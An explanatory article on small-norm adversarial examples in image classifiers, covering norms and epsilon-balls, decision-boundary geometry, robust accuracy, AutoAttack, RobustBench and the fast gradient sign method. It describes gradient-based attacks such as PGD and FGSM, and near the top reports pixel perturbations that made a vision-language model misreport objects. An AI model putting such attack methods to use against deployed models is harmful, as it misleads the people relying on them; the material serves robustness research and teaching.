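# Small-norm adversarial examples in deep networks: what they are, their geometry, and why decision boundaries lie close to data

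## What is a small-norm adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In a small-norm adversarial example, the alteration is tiny. A person notices little or no difference between a photograph and its altered copy, yet a neural network that labels the photograph correctly mislabels the copy, often with high confidence. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines adversarial examples as test inputs that resemble an original, for instance under some measure of distance, but change the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. Researchers first described them in deep image classifiers in 2013, and current systems are still vulnerable. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) made Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures and video, report a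 different object in 38% of image tests by changing each pixel by at most 4/255 of the intensity range, and in 36% of video tests with changes of at most 1/255.

### Pictures as points

A computer stores a grey picture as a list of brightness values. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test collection, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so each digit is a list of 784 numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. Colour pictures need three numbers per pixel, so a picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. A photograph from the much larger ImageNet collection, cropped to 224 pixels a side, has 150,528. If each number is treated as a coordinate, a picture is a point in a space with that many dimensions, called the input space. Almost every point in this space is a picture of static, and photographs occupy a tiny part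 of it. Altering a picture moves its point, and a slight alteration moves it only a short distance.

A classifier is a map from these points to class scores. Stanford's *CS231n 10th Anniversary Lecture 2* (2025) introduces the simplest version, a linear classifier that takes in 3,072 pixel values and outputs ten scores, each a weighted sum of those values. A neural network chains several such steps, called layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the network as F(x) = softmax(Z(x)), where Z(x) is the list of raw scores, or logits, that the last layer produces for the input x. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one and can be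 treated as probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the class with the largest logit is the classifier's answer.

All the points that get the same answer form a decision region. The decision boundary is the set of points where two regions meet, and at these points the two highest logits are equal. Suppose a network gives a picture a logit of 9 for "cat" and 5 for "dog", with every other class lower. The score gap between cat and dog is 4. This gap changes continuously as the point moves through input space, so the answer can turn from cat to dog only where the gap reaches zero. The picture's boundary distance is the length of the shortest move that changes the answer. A small-norm adversarial example exists exactly when this distance is small.

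The loss measures how wrong the network is on a given input. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label, so it is about 0.01 if that probability is 0.99 and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. The same calculus, applied with the weights fixed and the pixels free to vary, gives the input gradient, a vector whose entries are the rates at which the loss (or a score) changes with each coordinate. Anyone who has the weights can compute this gradient quickly, and it shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to raise the loss the most.

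Whether a change is small depends on the norm, the rule for measuring its size. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. The two norms can rank the same pair of changes in opposite orders. Turning one MNIST pixel from black to white has size 1 in both norms, while shifting all 784 pixels by 0.05 has an l-infinity size of 0.05 and an l2 size of 1.4. Carlini and Wagner concede that neither norm matches human perception exactly. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, which discards differences finer than 1/255 of the range. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that a classifier has no good reason to change its answer over differences that small.

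Stickers on road signs, printed eyeglass frames and image rotations can also fool classifiers, but they are not small-norm adversarial examples because they change at least some pixel values by a large amount. Nonsense images are a separate failure, in which a network detects an object with high confidence in a picture where a person would see none.

### From spam filters to photographs

People were deliberately fooling classifiers well before deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the research back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few well-chosen words could get a spam message past a linear filter while keeping it readable. The attacks changed the words with the largest weights first. A nonlinear classifier has no fixed weights of this kind, and for a while some researchers thought this protected it. Šrndić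 and Laskov, who built a nonlinear detector for malicious PDF files, reported in 2013 that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of such files past it. Biggio and Roli point out that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too crude for a nonlinear one.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) used the input gradient to evade a detector. The detector gives each input x a single score g(x), positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious input, the algorithm repeatedly steps in the direction in which g falls fastest. If a step goes beyond a set maximum distance from the start, the algorithm pulls the point back to that limit. Biggio and colleagues wanted an input that the detector would get confidently wrong, because a defender can stop one that barely crosses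 the boundary by shifting the threshold a little.

The first test used MNIST and a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s. With a total change of 5,000 grey levels, an average of about six per pixel, the altered 3s were reliably classified as 7s. The changes were plainly visible, but the images only weakly resembled a 7. On PDF files, where the attacker could add keywords but not remove any, five to ten additions were nearly always enough to evade a linear detector. Neural networks appeared much more robust because their score was almost flat far from the boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled. Later researchers encountered the same problem. Adding a term that drew the search towards known legitimate files allowed many of these attacks to make progress. Attacks worked nearly as well when they were computed on a substitute detector, trained on 100 files labelled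 with the original detector's outputs.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found the same phenomenon while trying to understand what deep networks had learned, by looking for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

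Their formulation is worth setting out, since it is the boundary distance in all but name. Take an image x, a classifier f and a label t that differs from the present one. Then find the change r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = t, with every coordinate of x + r between 0 and 1.

The second condition keeps the result a valid picture. The solution is the nearest image that the classifier labels t, and the shortest such r over all the wrong labels gives the boundary distance of a correctly classified image. Solving this exactly is hard for a deep network, because the requirement f(x + r) = t is all or nothing and offers a search no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a softer problem:

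minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, t), again with every coordinate of x + r between 0 and 1.

The loss term is low when the network favours t, and the constant c sets how heavily a large change is penalised. If c is too high, the search stays close to x and never reaches the label t. If c is too low, the search reaches t with a larger change than necessary. So they solved the problem for a series of values of c, using L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser, and looked for the value that gave the smallest successful change. This would find the exact answer if the loss were convex, meaning shaped like a single bowl, but a neural network's loss has many valleys, and the method may settle in a poor one. Any successful change still proves that the boundary is at least that close, so any error in the measured distance is an overestimate.

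Szegedy and colleagues ran it on several MNIST classifiers, and the table gives the figures they reported. Sizes are root-mean-square changes per pixel, which is the l2 length divided by the square root of the number of pixels. The last two columns refer to training images. "Weight decay" is a penalty on large weights during training.

| Classifier | Training error | Test error | Average change that brings accuracy to 0% | Error under Gaussian noise of 0.1 |
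|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, light weight decay | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 | 5.0% |
| Linear, extreme weight decay | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 | 18.3% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 | 0% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 | 0% |
| Autoencoder features with softmax | 0.57% | 1.9% | 0.086 | 0.8% |

The network in the third row misclassified fewer than 2% of new digits, but an average change of 0.058 per pixel, around 15 of 255 grey levels, was enough to make it misclassify every training digit. Random noise more than one and a half times as large caused no errors. Even with noise of standard deviation 1, which makes the digits hardly readable, about half of the classifications stayed correct. The lightly regularised linear classifier failed at almost the same size of change, so depth was not required. Extreme weight decay more than doubled the change needed,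 but the classifier then misclassified a fifth of the test digits.

Small adversarial changes also cause errors on images the networks were not trained on. In a second experiment, three similar networks failed completely on test digits at average adversarial changes between 0.058 and 0.062, about the same as for training images. Noise of 0.1 raised their error only from about 2% to a little under 3%.

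Larger networks that classified real photographs were even more fragile. For AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.006508, less than two grey levels per colour value. Szegedy and colleagues printed altered pictures for this network without hand-picking them, and AlexNet classified every one as an ostrich. They reported that they always found an adversarial example, for every network they studied and every sample they tried.

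The second experiment tested whether adversarial examples are accidents of one training run. If they were, a network trained on other data should classify them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves, trained networks on each half, and altered test digits until a network from the first half got all of them wrong. A network of the same design trained on the second half misclassified 5.9% of these digits, modestly more than the 2.4% it misclassified with noise of about the same size. When they stretched the same changes to a size of 0.1, the gap became much larger, with the second network misclassifying 43%, against 2.7% with noise of equal size. Plausibly, the smallest change that fools one network only just crosses that network's boundary, and the other network's boundary lies a little further along in a similar direction. A different network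 trained on the first half was easier to fool (26.2%, and 98% after stretching), so the particular training data and design matter, but they cannot be the whole cause.

### The puzzle

A deep network with 98% accuracy on unseen digits has evidently learned something general about digits, yet an imperceptible change to a digit it classifies correctly can make it give the wrong answer. Szegedy and colleagues showed experimentally that deep networks violate a smoothness assumption, which they describe as underlying many older methods. Under this assumption, a classifier should be most reliable right next to a digit it classifies correctly, because an imperceptible change does not turn one digit into another.

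The classes are far enough apart that a boundary between them need not lie close to the data. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.220 between a test image and a training image of another class, and 0.212 between two training images of different classes. Experimenters typically allow an attacker a perturbation of 0.031. For MNIST, the corresponding distances were 0.812 and 0.737, and the typical perturbation is 0.1. A boundary midway between the classes would leave every CIFAR-10 image a margin of more than 0.1, over three times what an attacker needs in practice.

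Yang and colleagues also proved that if whole classes, and not just the samples in a dataset, are this far apart, then a classifier exists that is correct on every natural image and on every point within half that separation of one. It gives each point the label of the nearest class. A dataset can't confirm that whole classes are this far apart, because it might lack rare pairs of near-identical images with different labels. The proof also shows only that the classifier exists. Nobody has the complete classes needed to measure the distances, so training has to find a boundary from samples. Still, the measurements rule out the simple explanation that images of cats and dogs lie close together in pixel space.

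The classes are well separated, and the network classifies new images correctly and tolerates random noise, yet nearly every image has a close neighbour that the network misclassifies. Goodfellow and colleagues compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade, because they work on natural data but fail at points that rarely occur in it.

Szegedy and colleagues offered a first guess at how all of this could be true at once. The wrongly classified points might form "pockets" of extremely low probability, scattered so densely that one lies near virtually every image. A test set would practically never contain a point from a pocket, and random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit one. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which occur in every interval of the number line even though a number drawn at random from an interval is practically never rational. The comparison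 cannot be literal for a network whose logits vary continuously, because any point that such a network gets clearly wrong is surrounded by other wrong points, so each pocket would have some volume, however small. Szegedy and colleagues said they did not know how often such points occur. Later work tested the guess by tracing the boundary around real images.

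## How does the epsilon-ball make the idea precise?

Anyone who wants to count how often a wrong answer lies near an image first has to fix what "near" means. Researchers do this by choosing a norm and a number ε (epsilon), the budget, and considering every input within that distance of a given input x. This set is the epsilon-ball around x. A changed picture must also stay a valid picture, so Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the allowed inputs as

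all z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε and every coordinate of z between 0 and 1.

They call this set the threat model, since it states what an attacker may do.

Only the l2 ball is round. In the l-infinity norm, each coordinate can move independently by up to ε, so the ball is a square in two dimensions, a cube in three and a hypercube in 3,072. At its corners, every coordinate has moved by the full ε. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the coordinates. Its ball is a square standing on one corner in two dimensions and an octahedron in three, and at each tip a single coordinate has moved by the full ε. The l0 "norm" counts how many coordinates have changed, not how far they moved. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling a change does not double the count, but researchers use it in the same way. For a picture of two pixels where only one may change, the l0 ball is a cross made of the horizontal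 and vertical lines through x, cut off where the pixel range ends.

### One point and one line

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, both mid-grey, so that x = (0.5, 0.5), and the classifier's score gap is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.8, where x₁ and x₂ are the pixels' brightness values. At x the gap is 1.5 + 2 − 2.8 = 0.7. The decision boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 2.8, and darkening the pixels moves the picture towards it.

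In the l-infinity norm, the smallest change that closes the gap darkens both pixels by the same amount t. This lowers the gap by 3t + 4t = 7t, so t = 0.1 is enough. In the l2 norm, the smallest change is perpendicular to the line, in the direction (0.6, 0.8). A step of length s lowers the gap by 3 × 0.6s + 4 × 0.8s = 5s, so s = 0.14. In the l1 norm, the smallest change darkens only the second pixel, where each unit of darkening lowers the gap by 4 instead of 3, and its size is 0.7/4 = 0.175. In the l0 norm, changing either pixel alone is enough.

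| Norm | Shape of the ball | Nearest point on the boundary | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | square | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.1 |
| l2 | disc | (0.416, 0.388) | 0.14 |
| l1 | diamond | (0.5, 0.325) | 0.175 |
| l0 | cross | (0.5, 0.325) or (0.267, 0.5) | 1 pixel |

Each distance is the size at which a growing ball first touches the line. The square touches it with a corner and the diamond with a tip. Even a tiny step past the line changes the answer, so with a budget of 0.12 this picture has an adversarial example in the l-infinity norm but none in l2 or l1. A claim that a classifier is "robust at 0.12" therefore means little without the norm.

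### The smallest change and the fixed budget

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. Much of the later work fixes ε in advance and tests whether the ball contains any error. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists both the average or median distance to the nearest adversarial example and the worst loss within a given ε as common definitions of robustness.

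Whoever knows the smallest distance can answer the fixed-budget question for every ε. If the nearest error to an image lies at 0.02, every ball of radius 0.02 or more contains an error and no smaller ball does. A search at a single budget reveals much less, since at best it shows on which side of the budget the distance falls. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use the smallest distances to define a whole curve:

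ρ(ε) = the share of test inputs whose smallest successful change is longer than ε.

An image the network already misclassifies needs no change, so its distance is zero. The curve therefore starts at clean accuracy when ε is 0 and can only stay level or fall as ε grows.

Two such curves can cross. For example, two networks might both classify the same ten images correctly. For network A, the nearest error lies at 0.035 for six images and at 0.01 for the other four. For network B, it lies at 0.08 for five images and at 0.02 for the other five. With a budget of 0.031, A withstands every attack on 60% of the images and B on 50%, so someone who tested only at that budget would pick A. But B is ahead at 0.015, with 100% to A's 60%, and at 0.05, with 50% to A's 0%. B's average distance to the nearest error is also twice A's (0.05 versus 0.025).

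Real rankings shift in this way too. Scionis and colleagues compared published defences at budgets other than the usual one. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved at least five places in the l2 ranking, and on ImageNet all ten models moved at least two places in the l-infinity ranking. Even so, papers have often reported only a single budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) counted 22 robustness papers from three machine-learning conferences, and 12 of them gave results for only one budget.

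### Changed answers and wrong answers

The term "adversarial example" is ambiguous, which rarely matters for photographs but matters a good deal in theory. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) separated several definitions that researchers had been using side by side. Let f(x) be the classifier's answer and c(x) the true label. Under the prediction-change definition, a nearby input x′ is adversarial if the classifier's answer changes, so that f(x′) ≠ f(x). Under the error-region definition, x′ must lie in the error set, which means f(x′) ≠ c(x′).

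The prediction-change and error-region definitions can disagree even when a classifier is perfect. Suppose a classifier always correctly says whether a single pixel is lighter or darker than 0.5, so it labels 0.51 light and 0.49 dark. With a budget of 0.02, the prediction-change definition makes 0.49 an adversarial example to 0.51 because the label changes. Under the error-region definition, no budget is large enough to produce an adversarial example, because the error set is empty.

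The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction, with the prediction-change version overstating robustness. Diochnos and colleagues studied inputs made of random bits, where the true label is "yes" if certain bits are all on. Suppose five bits matter, and the classifier has learned to require those five plus 95 irrelevant ones. It almost always answers "no", which is correct about 97% of the time because five random bits are all on in only one of 32 cases. By their formula, an attacker must flip 50 bits on average to change the classifier's answer, so it looks very robust. But turning on whichever of the five bits are off, which takes two or three flips on average, makes the true label "yes" while the classifier still answers "no". Diochnos and colleagues note that for many targets, Find-S, a textbook learning algorithm, produces classifiers with extra conditions like these.

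Most work on images assumes that the true label is constant throughout the ball, which removes the disagreement for inputs that the classifier gets right. For such an input, f(x) = c(x). If c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ in the ball, then f(x′) differs from f(x) exactly when it differs from c(x′). Within the ball, the distance to the decision boundary therefore equals the distance to the error set. The two distances still differ for an input that the classifier gets wrong, because that input is already in the error set, at distance zero. Crossing the boundary from there may correct the answer.

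Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, build the assumption into their definition by counting x′ as adversarial only if a ground-truth classifier, which stands for a person's judgement, puts x and x′ in the same class. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define robustness through the distance to the error set and state the assumption explicitly. Experimenters need the assumption because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, they usually have no labels for changed inputs and so cannot check f(x′) against c(x′). They instead compare f(x′) with the label of the original picture, which is a sound test only if the change preserves the true label. The choice among all these conditions hardly matters for accurate image classifiers and small budgets, where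 Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, treat them as nearly equivalent.

### Robust accuracy and how researchers measure it

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right everywhere in their epsilon-ball. It is the height of the curve ρ at one chosen ε. A closely related quantity is the worst-case risk,

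average over inputs x with label y of the largest loss(f(x′), y) among all x′ in the ball around x.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the worst-case risk is one minus the robust accuracy. With cross-entropy, the risk also depends on how much probability the network assigns to the correct class at the worst point in the ball. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made the cross-entropy version the target of adversarial training, where an inner step searches the ball for the input with the highest loss and an outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss there.

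The ball contains too many pictures to check one by one. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture may move by up to eight grey levels either way, each value has 17 possible settings. The ball can then hold 17³⁰⁷² different pictures, a number with 3,780 digits. Random sampling does not help much either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing the exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, which means that no efficient general method is known.

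So researchers bound the true robust accuracy from above and below. If an attack finds an error inside the ball, the model is not robust on that image, but a better attack might find errors that this one missed. The share of images that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that a particular ball contains no error. A simple kind of certificate limits how fast the scores can change. Suppose a network's score gaps provably change by at most 20 per unit of l2 distance. A correctly classified picture whose top score leads the next by 4 then has no adversarial example nearer than 4/20 = 0.2. Petersen and Zech prove a general result of this form, but they point out that a standard bound on the rate for a whole network grows exponentially with its depth. The true rate near a given picture may be far lower, in which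 case the certified distance is shorter than it needs to be.

Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack finds errors within epsilon of 400 of these, and a certificate proves that there are none within epsilon of another 200. The remaining 300 are undetermined, so the robust accuracy is between 20% and 50%. Croce and colleagues report that certificates often badly underestimate robustness, especially for networks not trained for certification, and their benchmark uses only the upper bound.

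How tight that bound is depends on the attack. The most popular one, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes the input gradient, takes a step that raises the loss, moves the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. In the l-infinity norm, each step moves every coordinate by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Croce and Hein identified two weaknesses in PGD. Its step size is fixed, and the results depend heavily on that size. It also usually maximizes the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient nearly vanishes when the network assigns its answer a probability close to 1, and the computer may then round that gradient to exactly zero. In one published CIFAR-10 defence, they found that nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, which left PGD without a useful direction to step in. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which does not change any of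 the network's answers, restored the gradient and revealed a much lower robust accuracy.

They put together AutoAttack to remove such accidents. It runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images that have survived so far:

- a version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes and climbs the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm with a loss that divides the score gap by the difference between the highest and a lower logit, so that rescaling the logits has no effect;
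- FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change instead of any error within the budget;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries to the network.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack.

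RobustBench, a public leaderboard, turned this test into a common standard. Croce and colleagues admit only classifiers that generally have non-zero input gradients, give the same answer every time for the same input and do not run an optimisation while classifying, because defences without these properties often defeat the standard attacks without moving the boundary. They also added a warning for models on which Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2% after the gradient-based attacks. Square Attack does not use gradients, so it should not beat attacks that use them, and when it does, the gradients are probably misleading.

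One defence, by Xiao and colleagues, triggered the warning. Its original paper reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered it to 7.40%. All three figures are upper bounds on the defence's true robust accuracy, which is unknown.

For most models, AutoAttack's results vary little between runs. When Croce and colleagues repeated the test with four random seeds on four models, the standard deviation never exceeded 0.018 percentage points. But an attack can miss the same errors every time, so consistent results aren't necessarily accurate. Scionis and colleagues criticise AutoAttack for not showing how far its results are from the best known ones. They built ensembles of smallest-change attacks and tested them on 13 defences. In the l2 norm, their ensemble came at least as close as AutoAttack to the best result from their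 whole pool of attacks on 12 of the 13 defences. It used 4,000 passes through the network per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566.

The older standard is still in general use. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) used AutoAttack to measure the robustness of their networks. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network in that paper had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

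### How large are the usual budgets?

For CIFAR-10, RobustBench sets the budget at 8/255 in the l-infinity norm and 0.5 in the l2 norm. These two numbers can't be compared directly because they use different norms.

An l-infinity budget of 8/255, or 0.0314, lets every value change by up to eight grey levels. If all 3,072 values change by that much, the l2 length of the change is 0.0314 × √3072 = 0.0314 × 55.4 = 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly, that l2 budget changes each value by only 0.5/55.4 = 0.009, or about 2.3 grey levels. An attacker can instead concentrate it, shifting 254 of the values by eight levels each or a single value by 127. Neither ball contains the other, because the corners of the l-infinity cube lie outside the l2 ball and the l2 ball extends far beyond the cube's faces. A network that is robust within one ball may therefore still fail in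 the other.

Croce and colleagues took these budgets from earlier papers, reasoning that a budget should be small enough that no ordinary picture changes its true class within the ball. The distances between classes that Yang and colleagues measured in CIFAR-10 fit this, since even the smallest is more than six times the l-infinity budget. But the geometry allows many other values, so the choice of 8/255 probably also reflects habit and the need for comparable scores. The choice of norms is partly a matter of convenience, because PGD has to move a point back into the ball at every step, and a simple formula does this for l2 and l-infinity balls.

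The same epsilon can also mean different changes to a picture, depending on how the software scales pixel values. The limit of 8/255, about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Many networks first standardise their inputs by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.25, a change of 0.031 in the picture becomes about 0.125 in the network's input.

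The l2 length of a change depends on the picture's resolution, but its l-infinity size does not. Replacing each pixel of both the picture and the adversarial change with a two-by-two block of copies leaves the largest change to any value the same but doubles the l2 length, because there are four times as many values. An l2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture moves each by a third of a grey level, and rounding to 8 bits would remove it. ImageNet's usual l-infinity budget of 4/255 is half of CIFAR-10's, yet it allows an l2 length of up to 6.09, three and a half times what CIFAR-10's budget allows. To compare l2 changes across resolutions, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues divide the squared length by the number of values, which gives the mean squared change per value. RobustBench uses 4/255 for every ImageNet model, whatever its resolution, on the grounds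 that the l-infinity limit applies to each value separately.

The usual norms may not suit data other than photographs. For inputs made of yes/no features, Carlini and colleagues suggest using the l0 norm, which counts how many features change, because a yes/no feature cannot change by a fraction such as 8/255. For malware, they doubt that the change needs to be small, since an attacker only has to keep the program working.

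## How do many tiny changes add up to a large one?

The usual limit for CIFAR-10 lets an attacker change each of a picture's 3,072 values by up to eight grey levels. Changing one value hardly affects a classifier's scores, but the attacker can change all 3,072 at once and choose whether each goes up or down. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that this is enough to produce adversarial examples, even in a classifier that only computes a weighted sum. Until then, researchers had mostly attributed them to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

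### The arithmetic of a weighted sum

Consider a classifier with two classes and a single score, w·x + b. Here w·x is short for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, the sum of the pixel values times their weights, and b is a constant. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other, so the size of the score is the score gap. If an attacker adds a change δ to the picture, the new score is

w·(x + δ) + b = (w·x + b) + w·δ.

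Suppose the score is positive and each δᵢ can be anything from −ε to ε. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker sets δᵢ to −ε wherever the weight wᵢ is positive and to +ε wherever it is negative. Every pixel then lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|, and together they lower it by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

If the weights have an average magnitude of m, the score changes by εmn. The l-infinity size of the change to the image is ε however many pixels there are, but its effect on the score grows with n. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography", after hiding a message inside an ordinary picture. The faint pattern that matches the weights determines the output, even if everything else in the picture is much stronger.

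The same reasoning works for other norms. The most that a change of size 1 can move the score is known as the dual norm of w. For l-infinity changes it is the l1 norm, as above. For l2 changes it is the l2 norm, because the best change points straight along w. For l1 changes it is the largest single weight, because the attacker does best to spend the whole budget on that pixel. A change of size ε moves the score by at most ε times the dual norm, which gives the distance to the boundary:

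distance = score gap / dual norm of w.

The two-pixel classifier has weights 3 and 4, so its dual norms are 7, 5 and 4. Dividing the score gap of 0.7 by each norm gives the distances found earlier by growing a ball until it touched the line. The table also includes a classifier with 3,072 weights, each either 0.1 or −0.1, and a picture with a score of 10.

| Norm of the change | Dual norm | Distance with 2 pixels | Distance with 3,072 values |
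|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | sum of the weights' magnitudes | 0.7/7 = 0.1 | 10/307.2 = 0.033 |
| l2 | Euclidean length of w | 0.7/5 = 0.14 | 10/5.54 = 1.8 |
| l1 | largest magnitude | 0.7/4 = 0.175 | 10/0.1 = 100 |

In the l-infinity norm, the larger classifier's boundary is 8.3 grey levels away, just outside the usual budget. Each value contributes only 0.0033 to the fall in the score, but 3,072 such contributions add up to 10. If a coin toss decided the sign of each change instead, most of the contributions would cancel. The typical size of the sum would be 0.0033 × √3072, or about 0.18, less than 2% of what the attacker needs. (The formula leaves out the limits of the pixel range. A black pixel cannot get any darker, so the true distance can be somewhat longer.)

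### From one slope to a deep network

Close to a given picture, a deep network's score gap usually behaves approximately like a weighted sum of the pixels, with the entries of its gradient as the weights. Dividing the score gap by the dual norm of its gradient therefore gives a first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary. With several rival classes, each class has its own ratio, and the estimate is the smallest one.

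The estimate can be exact for the many networks that use ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches between passing on its input and replacing it with zero, the whole network computes a weighted sum plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into pieces, each with its own fixed slope. Petersen and Zech prove for two classes that a step only slightly longer than the estimate produces an adversarial example, provided that the step stays inside the picture's piece and does not change the true class.

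Outside that piece, the estimate can be too low or too high. Suppose the gap is 2 and falls by 10 per unit of distance, so the estimate is 0.2. If the slope drops to 5 after a distance of 0.1, the gap there is still 1 and the boundary is at 0.3. If the slope rises to 20 at that distance, the boundary is at 0.15. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured curvature near 50 CIFAR-10 pictures and found that at every point the boundary curved towards the picture in some directions and away from it in others. The boundary was flatter in adversarially trained networks, so the estimate should be more accurate for them.

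Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, tested how well the slope of the loss at an image explains a network's vulnerability. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with various gradient penalties and forms of adversarial training, then attacked them with changes of up to 0.5% of the pixel range. The average size of the loss gradient predicted the share of successful attacks almost perfectly, whatever the training method. The result is weaker evidence about the usual budget of eight grey levels, because 0.5% is little more than one level and a larger change is more likely to leave the region where that slope is accurate.

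In another experiment, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average slope of the loss between a picture and its adversarial copy was about twice the slope at the picture itself, so a first-order estimate would have predicted only about half of the rise in the loss. Part of the gap may come from the cross-entropy loss, which steepens as the network's confidence in the correct class falls, even if the logits change at a constant rate.

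The type of certificate described earlier divides the score gap by a limit on how fast the gap can change, which only has to hold near the picture. If L is the gap's steepest slope in a ball of radius R around the picture, known as the Lipschitz constant on that ball, no change shorter than both R and gap/L can reach the boundary. In the example where the slope rises from 10 to 20, this guarantees a distance of 2/20 = 0.1, while the true distance is 0.15. Petersen and Zech choose R to make the guaranteed distance as long as possible. A larger ball allows a longer guarantee but may contain steeper slopes.

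Using the steepest slope in the entire input space avoids having to choose R, but that slope can be enormous. Batch normalisation is a common kind of layer that rescales a network's internal values according to their size across a batch of inputs. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that with such layers the steepest slope can grow exponentially with depth, even if every weight matrix only rotates or reflects its input and so stretches nothing. The proof uses specially chosen weights and inputs, so it does not establish that trained networks are this steep near real pictures, but it does show that limiting the size of each layer's weights is not enough to guarantee a useful distance.

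### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the linear argument into an attack. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once and then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x).

For a linear classifier with two classes, the fast gradient sign method finds exactly the worst change in the l-infinity ball. With ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of one such classifier, which told handwritten 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network the method is only a first-order approximation, but it needs a single gradient, whereas Szegedy and colleagues solved an optimisation problem for each picture.

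The table gives the results from 2014. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so the network is also piecewise linear.

| Classifier | Data | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

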